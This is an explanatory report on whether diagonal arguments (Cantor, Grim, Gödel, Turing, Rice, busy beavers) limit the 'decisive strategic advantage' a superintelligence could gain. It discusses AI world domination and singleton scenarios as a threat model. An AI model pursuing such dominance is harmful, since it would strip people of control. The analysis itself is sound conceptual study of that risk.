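# Do limits on omniscience limit the strategic advantage of a superintelligence?

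## What do the limits on omniscience say, and what is a decisive strategic advantage?

Omniscience means knowing every truth and believing no falsehood. Classical theology ascribes it to God. The philosopher Patrick Grim has argued since the 1980s that nothing could be omniscient, and his best-known argument rests on a theorem about infinite collections that the mathematician Georg Cantor published in 1891. The argument makes no assumption about what kind of being the knower is, so if it shows that a god can't be omniscient, it shows the same for a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive work.

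People's hopes and fears about superintelligence are mostly about power. Whoever first controls such a system, or the system itself, might get so far ahead that nobody else could resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead of that size a "decisive strategic advantage". A common view is that limits on omniscience don't limit how far ahead one can get, because overpowering a rival takes only a finite amount of useful knowledge. To test that view, we need to state both the limits and the advantage exactly.

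### The diagonal construction

Imagine a list that is supposed to contain every endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Cantor found a way to produce, from the list itself, a sequence that the list lacks. Here is the top left corner of one such list:

| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit | 5th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
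| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The diagonal, in bold, reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Swapping every digit gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. This new sequence differs from row 1 in its first digit, from row 2 in its second, and in general from row *n* in its *n*th digit, so it is nowhere on the list, however long the list is. Adding the missing sequence at the top makes a longer list with its own diagonal, and swapping the digits of that diagonal gives another missing sequence.

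The five-row example makes the method look weaker than it is, because there are 32 strings of five binary digits and any list of five must miss most of them. The infinite case is more interesting because even an endless list can't include every infinitely long string.

A proof of this shape is a diagonal argument: from any proposed complete list or procedure, it builds an item that the list leaves out or the procedure gets wrong. (Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem for arithmetic and Alan Turing's theorem about computer programs are diagonal arguments too.)

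The same table leads to Cantor's theorem, which is that a set always has more subsets than members. A subset is any selection from the members, including none or all of them. A finite set with *n* members has 2ⁿ subsets, so a set with three members has eight. For infinite sets, mathematicians define "more" by pairing. Set B is larger than set A if the members of A can be paired one to one with some of the members of B, but no such pairing includes every member of B.

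To prove the theorem, take any set *S* and assign to each member *x* some subset of *S*, called *f*(*x*). The table can record such an assignment. Let the members be the numbers at the heads of the columns, and let row *x* show the subset *f*(*x*), with 1 for "in" and 0 for "out". Row 1 then stands for the subset {2, 3, 5}. Flipping the diagonal picks out the members that lie outside their own subset:

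*D* = {*x* ∈ *S* : *x* ∉ *f*(*x*)}

In the table, *D* starts with 1 and 3. If some member *d* were assigned *D*, then *d* would belong to *D* if and only if it did not, which is impossible. So the assignment misses *D*, and since the assignment was arbitrary, every assignment misses some subset. There are at least as many subsets as members, because each member *x* has its own one-member subset {*x*}. Hence there are strictly more subsets than members.

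### Grim's argument against a set of all truths

What an omniscient being knew would make up a set of all truths. Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, argued in a few lines that there is no such set:

1. Suppose there is a set *T* of all truths, and pick one truth in it, *t*₁.
2. For every subset of *T* there is a truth about whether *t*₁ belongs to it. Either it does or it doesn't, and either way something is true.
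3. Different subsets give different truths, since each of these truths is about its own subset. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of *T*.
4. By Cantor's theorem, *T* has more subsets than members. So there are more truths than members of *T*.
5. Some truth is therefore missing from *T*, which was supposed to contain them all.

As a small example of step 2, let *T* contain just two truths, that snow is white and that grass is green. It has four subsets: the empty one, two with a single member, and *T* itself. Each subset gives a new truth, for example that "snow is white" does not belong to the empty subset. Adding these four truths to *T* gives it six members, and so 64 subsets and 64 truths about them. However many truths are added, *T* still has more subsets than members, so there are always more truths than it contains.

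We can even write down a truth that *T* leaves out. Let *m*(*S*) be the membership truth that goes with a subset *S*, and let *D* contain every *m*(*S*) that is in *T* but not in its own *S*. If *m*(*D*) were in *T*, it would belong to *D* if and only if it did not, which is impossible. So *m*(*D*) is a truth that *T* lacks. It concerns only whether *t*₁ belongs to the unusual set *D*, and much of what follows is about whether missing truths of this kind matters.

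Grim points out that there is also no set of all metamathematical truths (truths about mathematical systems), provided that truths about membership in sets of such truths count as metamathematical too. The same holds for any type of truth, provided that truths about membership in sets of truths of that type are also of that type.

In 1988 Grim offered this conclusion as a suggestion, "within any logic we have", and declined to call it a proof. In *Problems with Omniscience*, a later handbook chapter on theology, he called the assumption that truth reaches some final total provably false. He also considered several ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to hold that the truths form a "proper class", a collection that obeys tighter rules than a set and so escapes Cantor's theorem. Grim finds this ad hoc, because some truth will still hold of any collection of truths, whatever it is called. Alvin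 Plantinga and others have suggested that there are many truths but they don't form a single thing. Grim replies with a version of the argument that mentions no sets, only truths in the plural and relations between them. A third approach sorts truths into levels, so that no notion of truth covers every level at once, but then no notion of knowing all truths does either. The most drastic approach is to change the logic, for instance by giving up the law that every proposition is either true or false. Grim has worked on such logics with Nicholas Rescher, but considers adopting one a greater sacrifice than giving up omniscience.

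Philosophers can contest each of those replies. It makes sense to grant Grim's conclusion here, because if his argument failed, it would place no limit on a superintelligence.

Grim holds that knowledge, like the natural numbers, has no intrinsic maximum. For any natural number there is a greater one, and any body of knowledge, he argues, leaves out some truth, so there is always a larger body of knowledge. He is answering Plantinga, who had written that knowledge does have an intrinsic maximum, unlike the number of palm trees on an island.

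### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people at nearly everything, from original science to dealing with others and judging wisely. It might run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

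Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with the human brain and sets no upper limit. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, consider a superintelligence with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or any amount of computing power and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics. They chose this strong version because anything that limits it also limits weaker systems. Drawing on both definitions, this report uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive work but is still bound by the laws of physics.

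The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom distinguishes having this advantage from using it, for example to set up a "singleton", a single agency that makes the decisions for the whole world and is strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems.

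People have since used the term in arguments about national strategy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, one of which, the "dominance doctrine", centres on this advantage. Its adherents expect that the first actor to develop superintelligence will be able to easily neutralize its opponents' defences and dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically.

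*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition and then narrows it to having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents. This is much stricter than being able to win, since a chess player can beat an opponent every time without having an answer ready for every possible position.

On either definition, the advantage is relative to rivals. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party might also have to be safe from existing and future attacks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against racing to build superintelligence, write that "advantage is necessarily relative." They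 argue that if a superintelligence project improved a state's military capability only gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity, so the leader would gain a great deal but have no decisive lead.

Bostrom's critics read him the same way. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper written to refute his argument, states his core claim as one about a system with enough intelligence "relative to other intelligent systems". Its other objection is that he never defines intelligence in a measurable way, which leaves it unclear how large a gap would be enough. In a guest note to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. This figure is a ratio, so it would shrink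 if the rest of the world were smaller.

Omniscience does not depend on what anyone else knows. Grim insists that it means knowing literally everything, not just all of some limited class of propositions or as much as a being of a certain type could know. A being that fell short of omniscience would fall short by exactly as much if every other mind disappeared. A decisive advantage, by contrast, can be gained or lost because a rival collapses or catches up, even if its holder learns nothing.

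### The finite-knowledge reply

That contrast suggests a reply to Grim's argument, or at least to its use as reassurance. Although there is no greatest number, a million is still far greater than ten. When Heninger and Johnson's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that it treated two separate claims as one. He accepted that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but he thought there was ample headroom above humans, where headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best that any intelligence could achieve. His example was an AI that could imitate 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, all working together at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. Such an AI would be a very dangerous enemy even though it would not know everything.

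Spelled out, the finite-knowledge reply has three premises:

1. The limits on omniscience concern only exotic totalities, such as the collection of all truths.
2. A decisive strategic advantage needs only finite, practically relevant knowledge.
3. Such knowledge is available far beyond human levels.

If all three hold, the limits leave strategic advantage intact. Each of them could be false, and each would fail for its own reasons.

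The claim about exotic totalities would fall to a diagonal argument whose missing item was an ordinary question: short enough to state, with a definite answer, and of a kind that someone in a contest would want to have answered. Grim's chapter contains a hint of what this might look like. He calls it the Divine Liar, and it is a single sentence:

(1) X does not believe that (1) is true.

Any name can take the place of X. If the sentence is true, X does not believe it and so misses a truth. If it is false, X believes it and so believes a falsehood. The argument needs only one believer and one sentence about that believer, not the set of all truths. The sentence is artificial, and sorting truths into levels would rule it out. To refute the premise, someone would have to find the same structure in a machine, a program or an opponent. Even then the reply might survive, because the questions a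 superintelligence could not answer might not be the ones that decide who wins.

The stricter definition of the advantage is the obvious challenge to the claim that finite knowledge is enough. If dominance required a countermeasure to every possible move, and the possible moves were infinite, no finite set of answers would be enough. The leader would need a general procedure that gives the right answer in every case, which is the kind of procedure that some diagonal arguments show to be impossible. The claim would also be in doubt if a weaker side could find out what the stronger side had predicted and then do something else, since more knowledge might not help the stronger side.

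The word "only" is also doubtful for a more mundane reason, which is that an advantage may take factories, time or undivided control as well as knowledge. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies. Divided control would be a real obstacle, but it is unrelated to Cantor.

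The claim that such knowledge is available needs empirical as well as logical support, because knowledge can be finite and sufficient but still out of reach. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways in which a task can leave little headroom above human performance. It may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. They think that there are undoubtedly many tasks with ample headroom, so a few low ceilings would not refute the premise. The premise would fail if the ceilings in most of the fields that decide a conflict were low enough for people with ordinary abilities to stay close behind. The advantage is relative, so a ceiling matters only if it narrows the gap between the superintelligence and everyone else. For example, poor forecasts would take little away from a superintelligence's advantage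 if everyone else's forecasts were much worse.

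## What does the Cantorian argument rule out for a finite machine?

Grim set out to refute belief in a particular God, and how far his argument applies to a machine depends on his definitions. He takes omniscience to mean knowing literally everything, and he makes omniscience part of the meaning of "God". Under these definitions, nobody could discover that God is very knowledgeable but not omniscient.

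A superintelligence can fairly be described as "very knowledgeable but not omniscient", but it might still know everything about a limited subject. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 5,478 possible positions. A machine can store the best move for each and play perfectly, no matter what else it doesn't know. The same goes for much larger classes, such as the phone numbers of everyone alive. Grim's argument does not apply to such a class, because the further truths it generates, such as that Ann's number belongs to a certain set of numbers, are not themselves phone numbers.

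### Counting without Cantor

A physical machine has finite memory, and that alone keeps it from being omniscient. Even trivial truths are infinite in number (1 is not 2, 1 is not 3, and so on), so a machine that tried to store each one would run out of memory.

A short program can compare two numbers without storing the answers in advance, but if it reads each number only once, the machine's memory limits how long the numbers can be. Suppose the machine has *n* bits of memory, and so 2ⁿ possible states. It reads a string of *n* + 1 binary digits, then a second string of the same length, and has to say whether the two were the same. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible first strings but only 2ⁿ states (with two bits of memory, eight strings and four states), so at least two different strings, *A* and *B*, must leave the machine in the same state. If the second string is *A*, the machine will give the same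 answer whether the first was *A* or *B*, and in one of those cases it will be wrong.

For a machine with a trillion bits of memory, the argument guarantees a mistake only on strings more than a trillion digits long, which is hardly alarming. But a guaranteed mistake is enough to rule out omniscience, and the argument doesn't rely on sets of truths.

More time would not help. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, the physicist Frank Tipler (1989) points out that a computer with finite storage would eventually start to repeat itself. With *n* bits, it can pass through at most 2ⁿ states before it returns to an earlier one, and without new input it then repeats the same sequence. It would need more memory to keep learning.

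Physics allows a large but finite amount of memory. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd estimates that the universe within our horizon could register about 10⁹⁰ bits if every degree of freedom of every particle were used. Including gravity raises the figure to about 10¹²⁰, although Lloyd says an accurate figure will require a full quantum theory of gravity.

### Stored and derivable knowledge

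Suppose a machine knows 300 independent facts, meaning that none of them follows from the others. These facts have 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. As in Grim's argument, each subset comes with a truth about whether some chosen fact, say the first, belongs to it. Storing each of these truths separately, even as a single bit, would take about as much memory as Lloyd estimates all the matter in the universe could hold. With 400 facts, fewer than a short guidebook contains, the number of subsets is about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, which exceeds even his larger estimate.

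Yet the machine can answer every one of these questions with one simple rule. Anyone who asks about a subset has to specify it, for instance with a string of 300 digits in which 1 means that a fact is included and 0 means that it is not. To determine whether the first fact belongs to the subset, the machine only has to read the first digit. It can therefore produce any of 2 × 10⁹⁰ truths while storing only 300 facts and one rule.

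Stored knowledge is what the machine has in memory, and derivable knowledge is what it can work out when it needs to. People rely on derivable knowledge all the time. Hardly anyone has memorised that 48,213 is less than 48,977, but everyone who can read numbers knows it well enough to use it. Grim assumes at least as much about his omniscient being in one of his other arguments, where it knows whatever follows from what it knows, at least in arithmetic.

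A machine is also limited in what it can derive. The set of everything it could ever derive is infinite, and this set has more subsets than there are finite descriptions, because all finite descriptions can be listed in order of length but the subsets cannot be listed. Most of the truths that Cantor's theorem adds are therefore about subsets that no finite question could single out, so an enemy could not ask about them and no plan could mention them.

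A truth matters to a plan if learning it would change the plan. Truths about which facts belong to which collections almost never matter. A planner that knows a bridge is closed on Sundays learns nothing more about the bridge by finding out that this fact belongs to a particular collection of 150 facts. A rival could make such a truth matter by betting on it, but he would have to describe the collection to state the bet, and the machine could then look up the answer.

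Other truths about subsets would be more useful to know. Consider 300 substations in a power grid and, for each group of them, whether losing the whole group at once would black out the capital. There are again 2³⁰⁰ groups, and both an attacker and a defender would want the answers. If the grid follows known laws, a machine can simulate the loss of any group on request. If the outcomes followed no pattern, the machine could not know nearly all of them, because no memory could store them and no short rule could generate them. That would limit useful knowledge, but the limit would come from the number of combinations rather than from a diagonal argument, and it would apply to the machine's rivals too.

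Grim also argues that some truths can be known by only one being. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket until he realises that the sack is in his own cart. The shopper learns "I am making a mess". Grim argues that nobody else can know exactly that, since others can know only that a man they identify by name or by sight is making a mess. Such truths do guide action, because the shopper has no reason to stop and fix the sack until he knows that it's his. But a planner needs only the truths of this kind about itself, and Grim's argument doesn't rule out a machine knowing those. The machine can't know what an enemy general knows when he thinks "I am surrounded", but it can know that the general is surrounded, which is enough to plan an attack on him.

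### Knowledge that grows without end

Suppose now that a machine can keep adding memory for ever. Two claims about it are easy to confuse:

- For every truth, there is a stage at which the machine knows it.
- There is a stage at which the machine knows every truth.

A machine that counts upwards from 1 eventually reaches every positive whole number, but it never reaches a stage where it has counted them all. In the same way, a machine could eventually learn every truth in some class without ever knowing them all at once. If its memory is finite at every stage, it can never know infinitely many independent truths at once.

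The first claim is also false for truths in general, which Cantor's method can show and finite counting cannot. Everything the machine learns, across all stages, fits on one infinite list. No such list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and for each sequence there is a separate truth about whether it begins with a 1. The machine therefore never learns most of these truths.

The Cantorian argument does not apply to truths that can be stated in a given language, because every sentence is finite and the sentences can all be put on one list. How many of these truths a single program can settle depends on the kind of question. For example, to find out whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, a program can try one candidate after another, taking turns among equations if it has many. If there is a solution, the program will eventually find it and can confirm that it works.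 If there is none, the search never ends, but the program can answer "no" provisionally and change its answer if a solution turns up. It therefore settles on the right answer for every equation after at most one change, but while its answer is "no", the search alone cannot show whether that answer is final.

For some questions no program can do even that. One example is whether an equation has solutions for infinitely many values of one of its unknowns. Neither finding another solution nor going a long time without one proves the answer. Logicians have proved that no single program settles on the right answer for every equation of this kind.

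A machine could therefore reach many truths in the limit that it could never be sure of. In a conflict, it may also reach them too late, because plans have deadlines and reaching a truth "at some stage" could take any amount of time.

### Who claims that a machine could be omniscient?

Very few people have claimed omniscience for anything like a machine. The clearest case is Tipler, who defines life as a form of information processing and argues that it could continue until the end of time. His theory requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Storing a bit of information takes more energy as the temperature rises, and the temperature would go to infinity near the end of a collapse. But most collapsing universes would contract at different rates in different directions, and Tipler calculates that the resulting temperature differences would supply enough energy to process an infinite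 amount of information in a finite time. He calls the final state the Omega Point. Because it would contain infinite stored information, he calls it omniscient and says that it "knows whatever it is possible to know about the physical universe". In an earlier book, quoted in Religion Online's *The Final Anthropic Principle*, he and John Barrow wrote more cautiously that a modern theologian might wish to say this.

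Tipler keeps the two claims about stages separate, placing the final state outside time and describing all the earlier states as non-omniscient. But he infers omniscience from infinite storage too quickly, because an endless list can still leave things out, as a list of all the even numbers leaves out 7. Knowing everything that can be known about the physical universe also falls short of omniscience under Grim's rules, because it covers only a limited class of truths.

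The physics is also doubtful. Tipler needs a closed universe that eventually collapses, but astronomers have found since 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes a collapse look unlikely. Tipler writes on his web page, *The Omega Point Theory*, that a closed universe follows from the most fundamental laws of physics. Even if he were right, omniscience would come too late to give anyone an advantage. He explains in an interview, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that life would have to gain control of the entire universe just to survive in such a world, so nobody would be left to overpower by the time omniscience arrived at the end of time.

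Bostrom does not claim that a superintelligence would be omniscient. His preliminary definition, which Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes in a critical lecture, only compares a superintelligence with the best current human minds. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that superintelligences are presumably not all-knowing. It adds that "bounded" does not mean "small", just as a supernova is extremely hot but not infinitely hot. Strategic advantage depends on how a superintelligence compares with its rivals. It might be unable to state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but a human should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, because the superintelligence would already have allowed for any reason the human could give.

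Heninger and Johnson come closest to finding an opponent who believes in unlimited machines when they write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence's power is practically unbounded. But someone could assume this without thinking that the system knows every truth.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests language models on 6,000 factual questions and penalises wrong answers, which loosely matches the two halves of the definition of omniscience, knowing truths and believing no falsehoods. The most accurate models at launch answered 39% correctly, and the best accuracy on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* has since risen to 68%. A model that scored 100% would know the answers to those 6,000 questions, which is again every truth in a limited class.

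### If Grim's argument fails

Philosophers disagree about whether Grim's argument works. The best-known dispute is his correspondence with Plantinga, published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim 1993). Plantinga accepts that there is no set of all truths, but he doesn't see why that would rule out a being that knows each of them. When Grim restates the argument without sets, Plantinga denies that the diagonal item it needs exists, such as a proposition about exactly those propositions that fail a certain condition. He holds that when premises lead to a contradiction, one should give up the least obvious. He finds it far more obvious that every proposition is either true or not true than that the diagonal proposition exists. Grim replies that even if the rejected item is only a "condition" or a "specification", there will still be a separate truth about each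 of these, and the argument can start again from them.

Plantinga's more serious objection is that the argument defeats itself. Grim's reasoning implies that no proposition is about all propositions. But that statement is itself about all propositions, since it says of each one that it isn't about all of them, so if it were true, it could not exist. Plantinga adds that at least one of the argument's premises must also be about all propositions, and so has the same problem. Grim replies that he can avoid asserting anything himself and instead derive a contradiction from his opponent's beliefs. Alternatively, he can say that the notion of a proposition about all propositions is incoherent, like that of a round square. Plantinga answers this second reply by saying that to call a notion incoherent is to say that nothing falls under it, which again asserts that no proposition is about all propositions.

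Grim (2000), in *The Being That Knew Too Much*, took the charge seriously and wrote that it had given him "the gravest second thoughts" about this part of his work, although he still saw no hope for omniscience in them. He suggested that even if the argument has no general conclusion, it can serve as a "logic bomb" against each new claim of omniscience. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, objects that the same argument would also refute harmless statements such as "all existing things exist". He also points to a 2008 paper in which Rescher and Grim wrote that Cantor's theorem is not sufficient ground for calling such vast collections impossible. Lembke reads this as close to a retraction, and is puzzled that Grim went on defending the argument elsewhere.

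If Plantinga is right, Cantor's argument doesn't rule out an omniscient God. But a machine with *n* bits of memory still can't tell all strings of *n* + 1 digits apart. The charge of self-defeat doesn't apply to that result, because the result concerns one machine and one kind of question rather than all propositions.

Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, objects to the argument on different grounds. He thinks truth is more like water than like marbles. One can divide a cup of water in any number of ways, and every part is still water, so the cup contains no definite number of waters. Similarly, he takes a proposition to be something like a picture, and any part of a picture of a llama is a picture of part of the llama. On this view, there is no definite number of truths for Cantor's theorem to apply to, and being omniscient means grasping a single representation of the whole actual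 world that is accurate throughout and complete at every level of detail.

In one version of Catterson's view, a truth exists only once some mind has formed the representation, much as a statue exists only once someone has carved it. The 2 × 10⁹⁰ truths about subsets of 300 facts would then be only possibilities until somebody asked about them, and a machine that had not formed them would not be missing anything. But it would still need the complete picture of the world. Lloyd's estimates are also lower bounds on the number of bits a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe, and registering even the smaller estimate takes every degree of freedom of every particle. A machine that held the complete picture would therefore have to be as large as the universe, which would leave no room for a rival.

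## Do all diagonal results concern exotic totalities?

Diagonal arguments apply to arithmetic, ordinary computer programs and machines whose descriptions fit on a page, as well as to exotic totalities such as the collection of all truths. The Divine Liar, "X does not believe that this sentence is true", was a first hint of this. The first premise of the finite-knowledge reply, that the limits on omniscience concern only exotic totalities, is therefore false as stated.

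### From the Divine Liar to a printing machine

One objection to the Divine Liar is that the sentence expresses nothing. Grim replies that a sentence that expresses nothing is not true, so a being that believes only truths doesn't believe that it is true. That is exactly what the sentence states, so anyone who makes the objection is committed to the sentence.

Sorting truths into levels resolves the Divine Liar because that sentence contains the word "true". It doesn't affect a similar sentence that is only about what a machine prints. Suppose a machine never prints a false sentence. If it printed "The machine never prints this sentence," that sentence would be false. So the machine never prints it, and the sentence is true. The machine can't print this truth, although anyone else can write it down.

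Gödel showed how to avoid the phrase "this sentence," which may still look like a trick. He gave every sentence a code number, so that statements about sentences become statements about numbers, and then constructed a statement about the number that is the statement's own code.

### The Knower

Grim uses the same coding in a second argument against omniscience, the paradox of the Knower. It starts from the basic truths of arithmetic and three conditions on a being's knowledge:

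1. If the being knows *A*, then *A* is true.
2. The being knows that this is so: it knows "if I know *A*, then *A*".
3. If *B* follows from *A* by arithmetic and logic, and the being knows *A*, then it knows *B*.

Together, the conditions lead to a contradiction, though each looks harmless for an omniscient being. Gödel's coding gives a sentence *D* that is provably equivalent to "the being does not know *D*". If the being knows *D*, then *D* is true by the first condition, so the being does not know *D*, which is a contradiction. The being therefore does not know *D*, so *D* is true by the equivalence.

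This reasoning used only arithmetic and one instance of the first condition, "if the being knows *D*, then *D*". So *D* follows from that instance. The being knows that instance (by the second condition) and therefore knows *D* (by the third). But we have just shown that it does not know *D*.

A real reasoner has to give up at least one of the conditions. People fail the third, since, as Grim notes, ordinary knowers may well not know everything that their knowledge entails. A computer with limited time fails it too. But this is not much of an escape, because the proof of *D* takes only a few lines and a competent machine could follow it. Such a machine must give up the second condition, at least for *D*: it can't know that its own knowledge of *D* would guarantee *D*. (Löb's theorem makes a similar point exact for formal proof.)

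### Programs that halt and programs that don't

*D* is still an odd sentence, and a defender of the premise could say that nobody needs to know it. The halting problem is harder to dismiss. The problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Many ordinary questions take this form. For example, a program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

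Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure solves the halting problem. In modern terms, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that a program *H* gives the right answer, "halts" or "runs for ever", for every program and every input.
2. Write a program *C* that takes the text of a program *P* as its input. *C* uses *H* to find out whether *P* halts when *P* gets its own text as input. If the answer is "halts", *C* enters an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", *C* stops.
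3. Run *C* on its own text. If *H*'s answer about this run is "halts", *C* loops for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", *C* stops. Either way *H* is wrong.

This is Cantor's table again, with a row for each program, a column for each program text, and a 1 wherever the program halts on that text. The diagonal shows what each program does on its own text, and *C* does the opposite. But *C* is an ordinary program, a finite text a few lines longer than *H*.

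Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly everything one might want to know about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program produces for which inputs, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem states that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send out a password file. Given any program *P* and input *x*, we could write a new program *Q* that runs *P* on *x* with *P*'s output blocked, then sends the file. *Q* sends the file if and only if *P* halts on *x*, so applying the checker to *Q* would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties if we replace sending the file with another behaviour.

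Whether a program leaks passwords is a short, ordinary question with a definite answer, and an attacker or a defender would want to know that answer. It is therefore a counterexample to the premise that all diagonal results concern exotic totalities. But the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains any network commands, or what a program does within a fixed number of steps, which one can learn by running it. A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe, if its users accept losing some safe programs.

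### Truths that a system cannot prove

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns proof. Let *T* be a system of axioms and rules strong enough to describe how programs run. Suppose a program can list all of *T*'s theorems, and all of them are true. (Weaker assumptions are enough, but this version is simpler.) bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* proves Gödel's theorem with a machine *M* that goes through the theorems of *T* one by one and stops if it finds the sentence *F*, "*M* never stops."

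If *F* were false, *M* would stop. But *M* stops only if it finds *F* among the theorems, and all the theorems are true, so *F* would be true, which is a contradiction. So *F* is true, and *M* never stops. *M* therefore never finds *F* among the theorems, so *T* cannot prove *F*.

Making *F* a new axiom gives a stronger system, but that system has its own machine and its own truth that it cannot prove. Grim imagines an ideal knower who knows every consequence of a list of basic facts, including basic arithmetic and perhaps a googolplex of facts about biochemistry. If a program could list those basic facts, the knower still misses some truth of arithmetic.

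Grim also considers learners that can withdraw axioms by trial and error, much as a program can withdraw a provisional "no" about an equation. But the logician R. G. Jeroslow showed that if such a learner must be consistent and accept every consequence of what it accepts, it can't settle on every truth of the form "all numbers pass this test", even when a program can carry out the test.

### General procedures and single cases

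Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a general procedure, but they don't make any single case undecidable. For one program and one input, either a program that prints "halts" or one that prints "runs for ever" is correct, and the only difficulty is finding out which. Even *C* is a problem only for the *H* it was built from. A different program can get *C* right, although it will fail on some other program.

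Gödel's theorem comes closer to ruling out a single case, because *F* is a particular sentence that is unprovable in *T*. But anyone who accepts that the theorems of *T* are true can prove *F* by the argument above.

The halting problem is undecidable, but individual cases that were once open can later be solved. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, a page on machines whose halting depends on hard mathematical problems, describes a machine from James Randels's 1965 dissertation that never halts if Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Nobody knew whether it would halt until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994.

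### Busy beavers

A defender of the reply might still argue that the limits matter only for infinite collections of cases, and that everything about a finite object can be known in principle. The busy beaver numbers are a good test of this idea.

A Turing machine is a very simple computer that moves along an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The busy beaver number *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states can take before halting when started on a tape of zeros. There are only finitely many machines with *n* states, so *S*(*n*) is a definite whole number.

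The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fifth is 47,176,870 by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The proof is written in Coq, a program that checks proofs. The fifth value was the first new one found in over 40 years.

No program can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, because such a program would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a machine with *n* states halts, one could run it for *S*(*n*) steps. If it were still running after that, it would never halt.

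Nobody knows the sixth value, *S*(6), but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound. The first step is a tower of powers of 10 (10 to the power of 10, and so on) eight levels high. The second is a tower with as many levels as that number, and the third is a tower with as many levels as the second number. *S*(6) is larger than the third number. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that it is physically impossible to write out such numbers in standard notation. Finding the exact value would also require determining whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever halts. Its behaviour resembles the Collatz problem, a famously hard question about repeatedly applying a simple rule to whole numbers.

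Even so, individual cases are still being solved. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reports that the list of undecided six-state machines shrank from 964 to 797 between 8 and 30 September 2026, and attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

For larger machines, Gödel's theorem sets a firmer limit. A machine can go through all possible proofs in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts. But ZF can't prove this, because by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the first explicit machine whose halting ZF can't settle was built in 2016 and had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was 432, and in October 2026 a series of improvements, several made with ChatGPT or Claude,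 brought it down to 215.

So if ZF is consistent, it can't prove the value of *S*(215). A proof of that value could be extended to a proof that the machine never halts, by simulating it for *S*(215) steps and checking that it hadn't halted. The machine's 430 instructions take only about 4,200 bits, roughly as much as 500 typed characters. The standard axioms of mathematics can therefore fail to settle a question even when it can be stated in a short finite text, so finiteness alone doesn't save the premise. The limit may be much lower than 215 states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2025) suggests in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that it could be seven, eight or nine.

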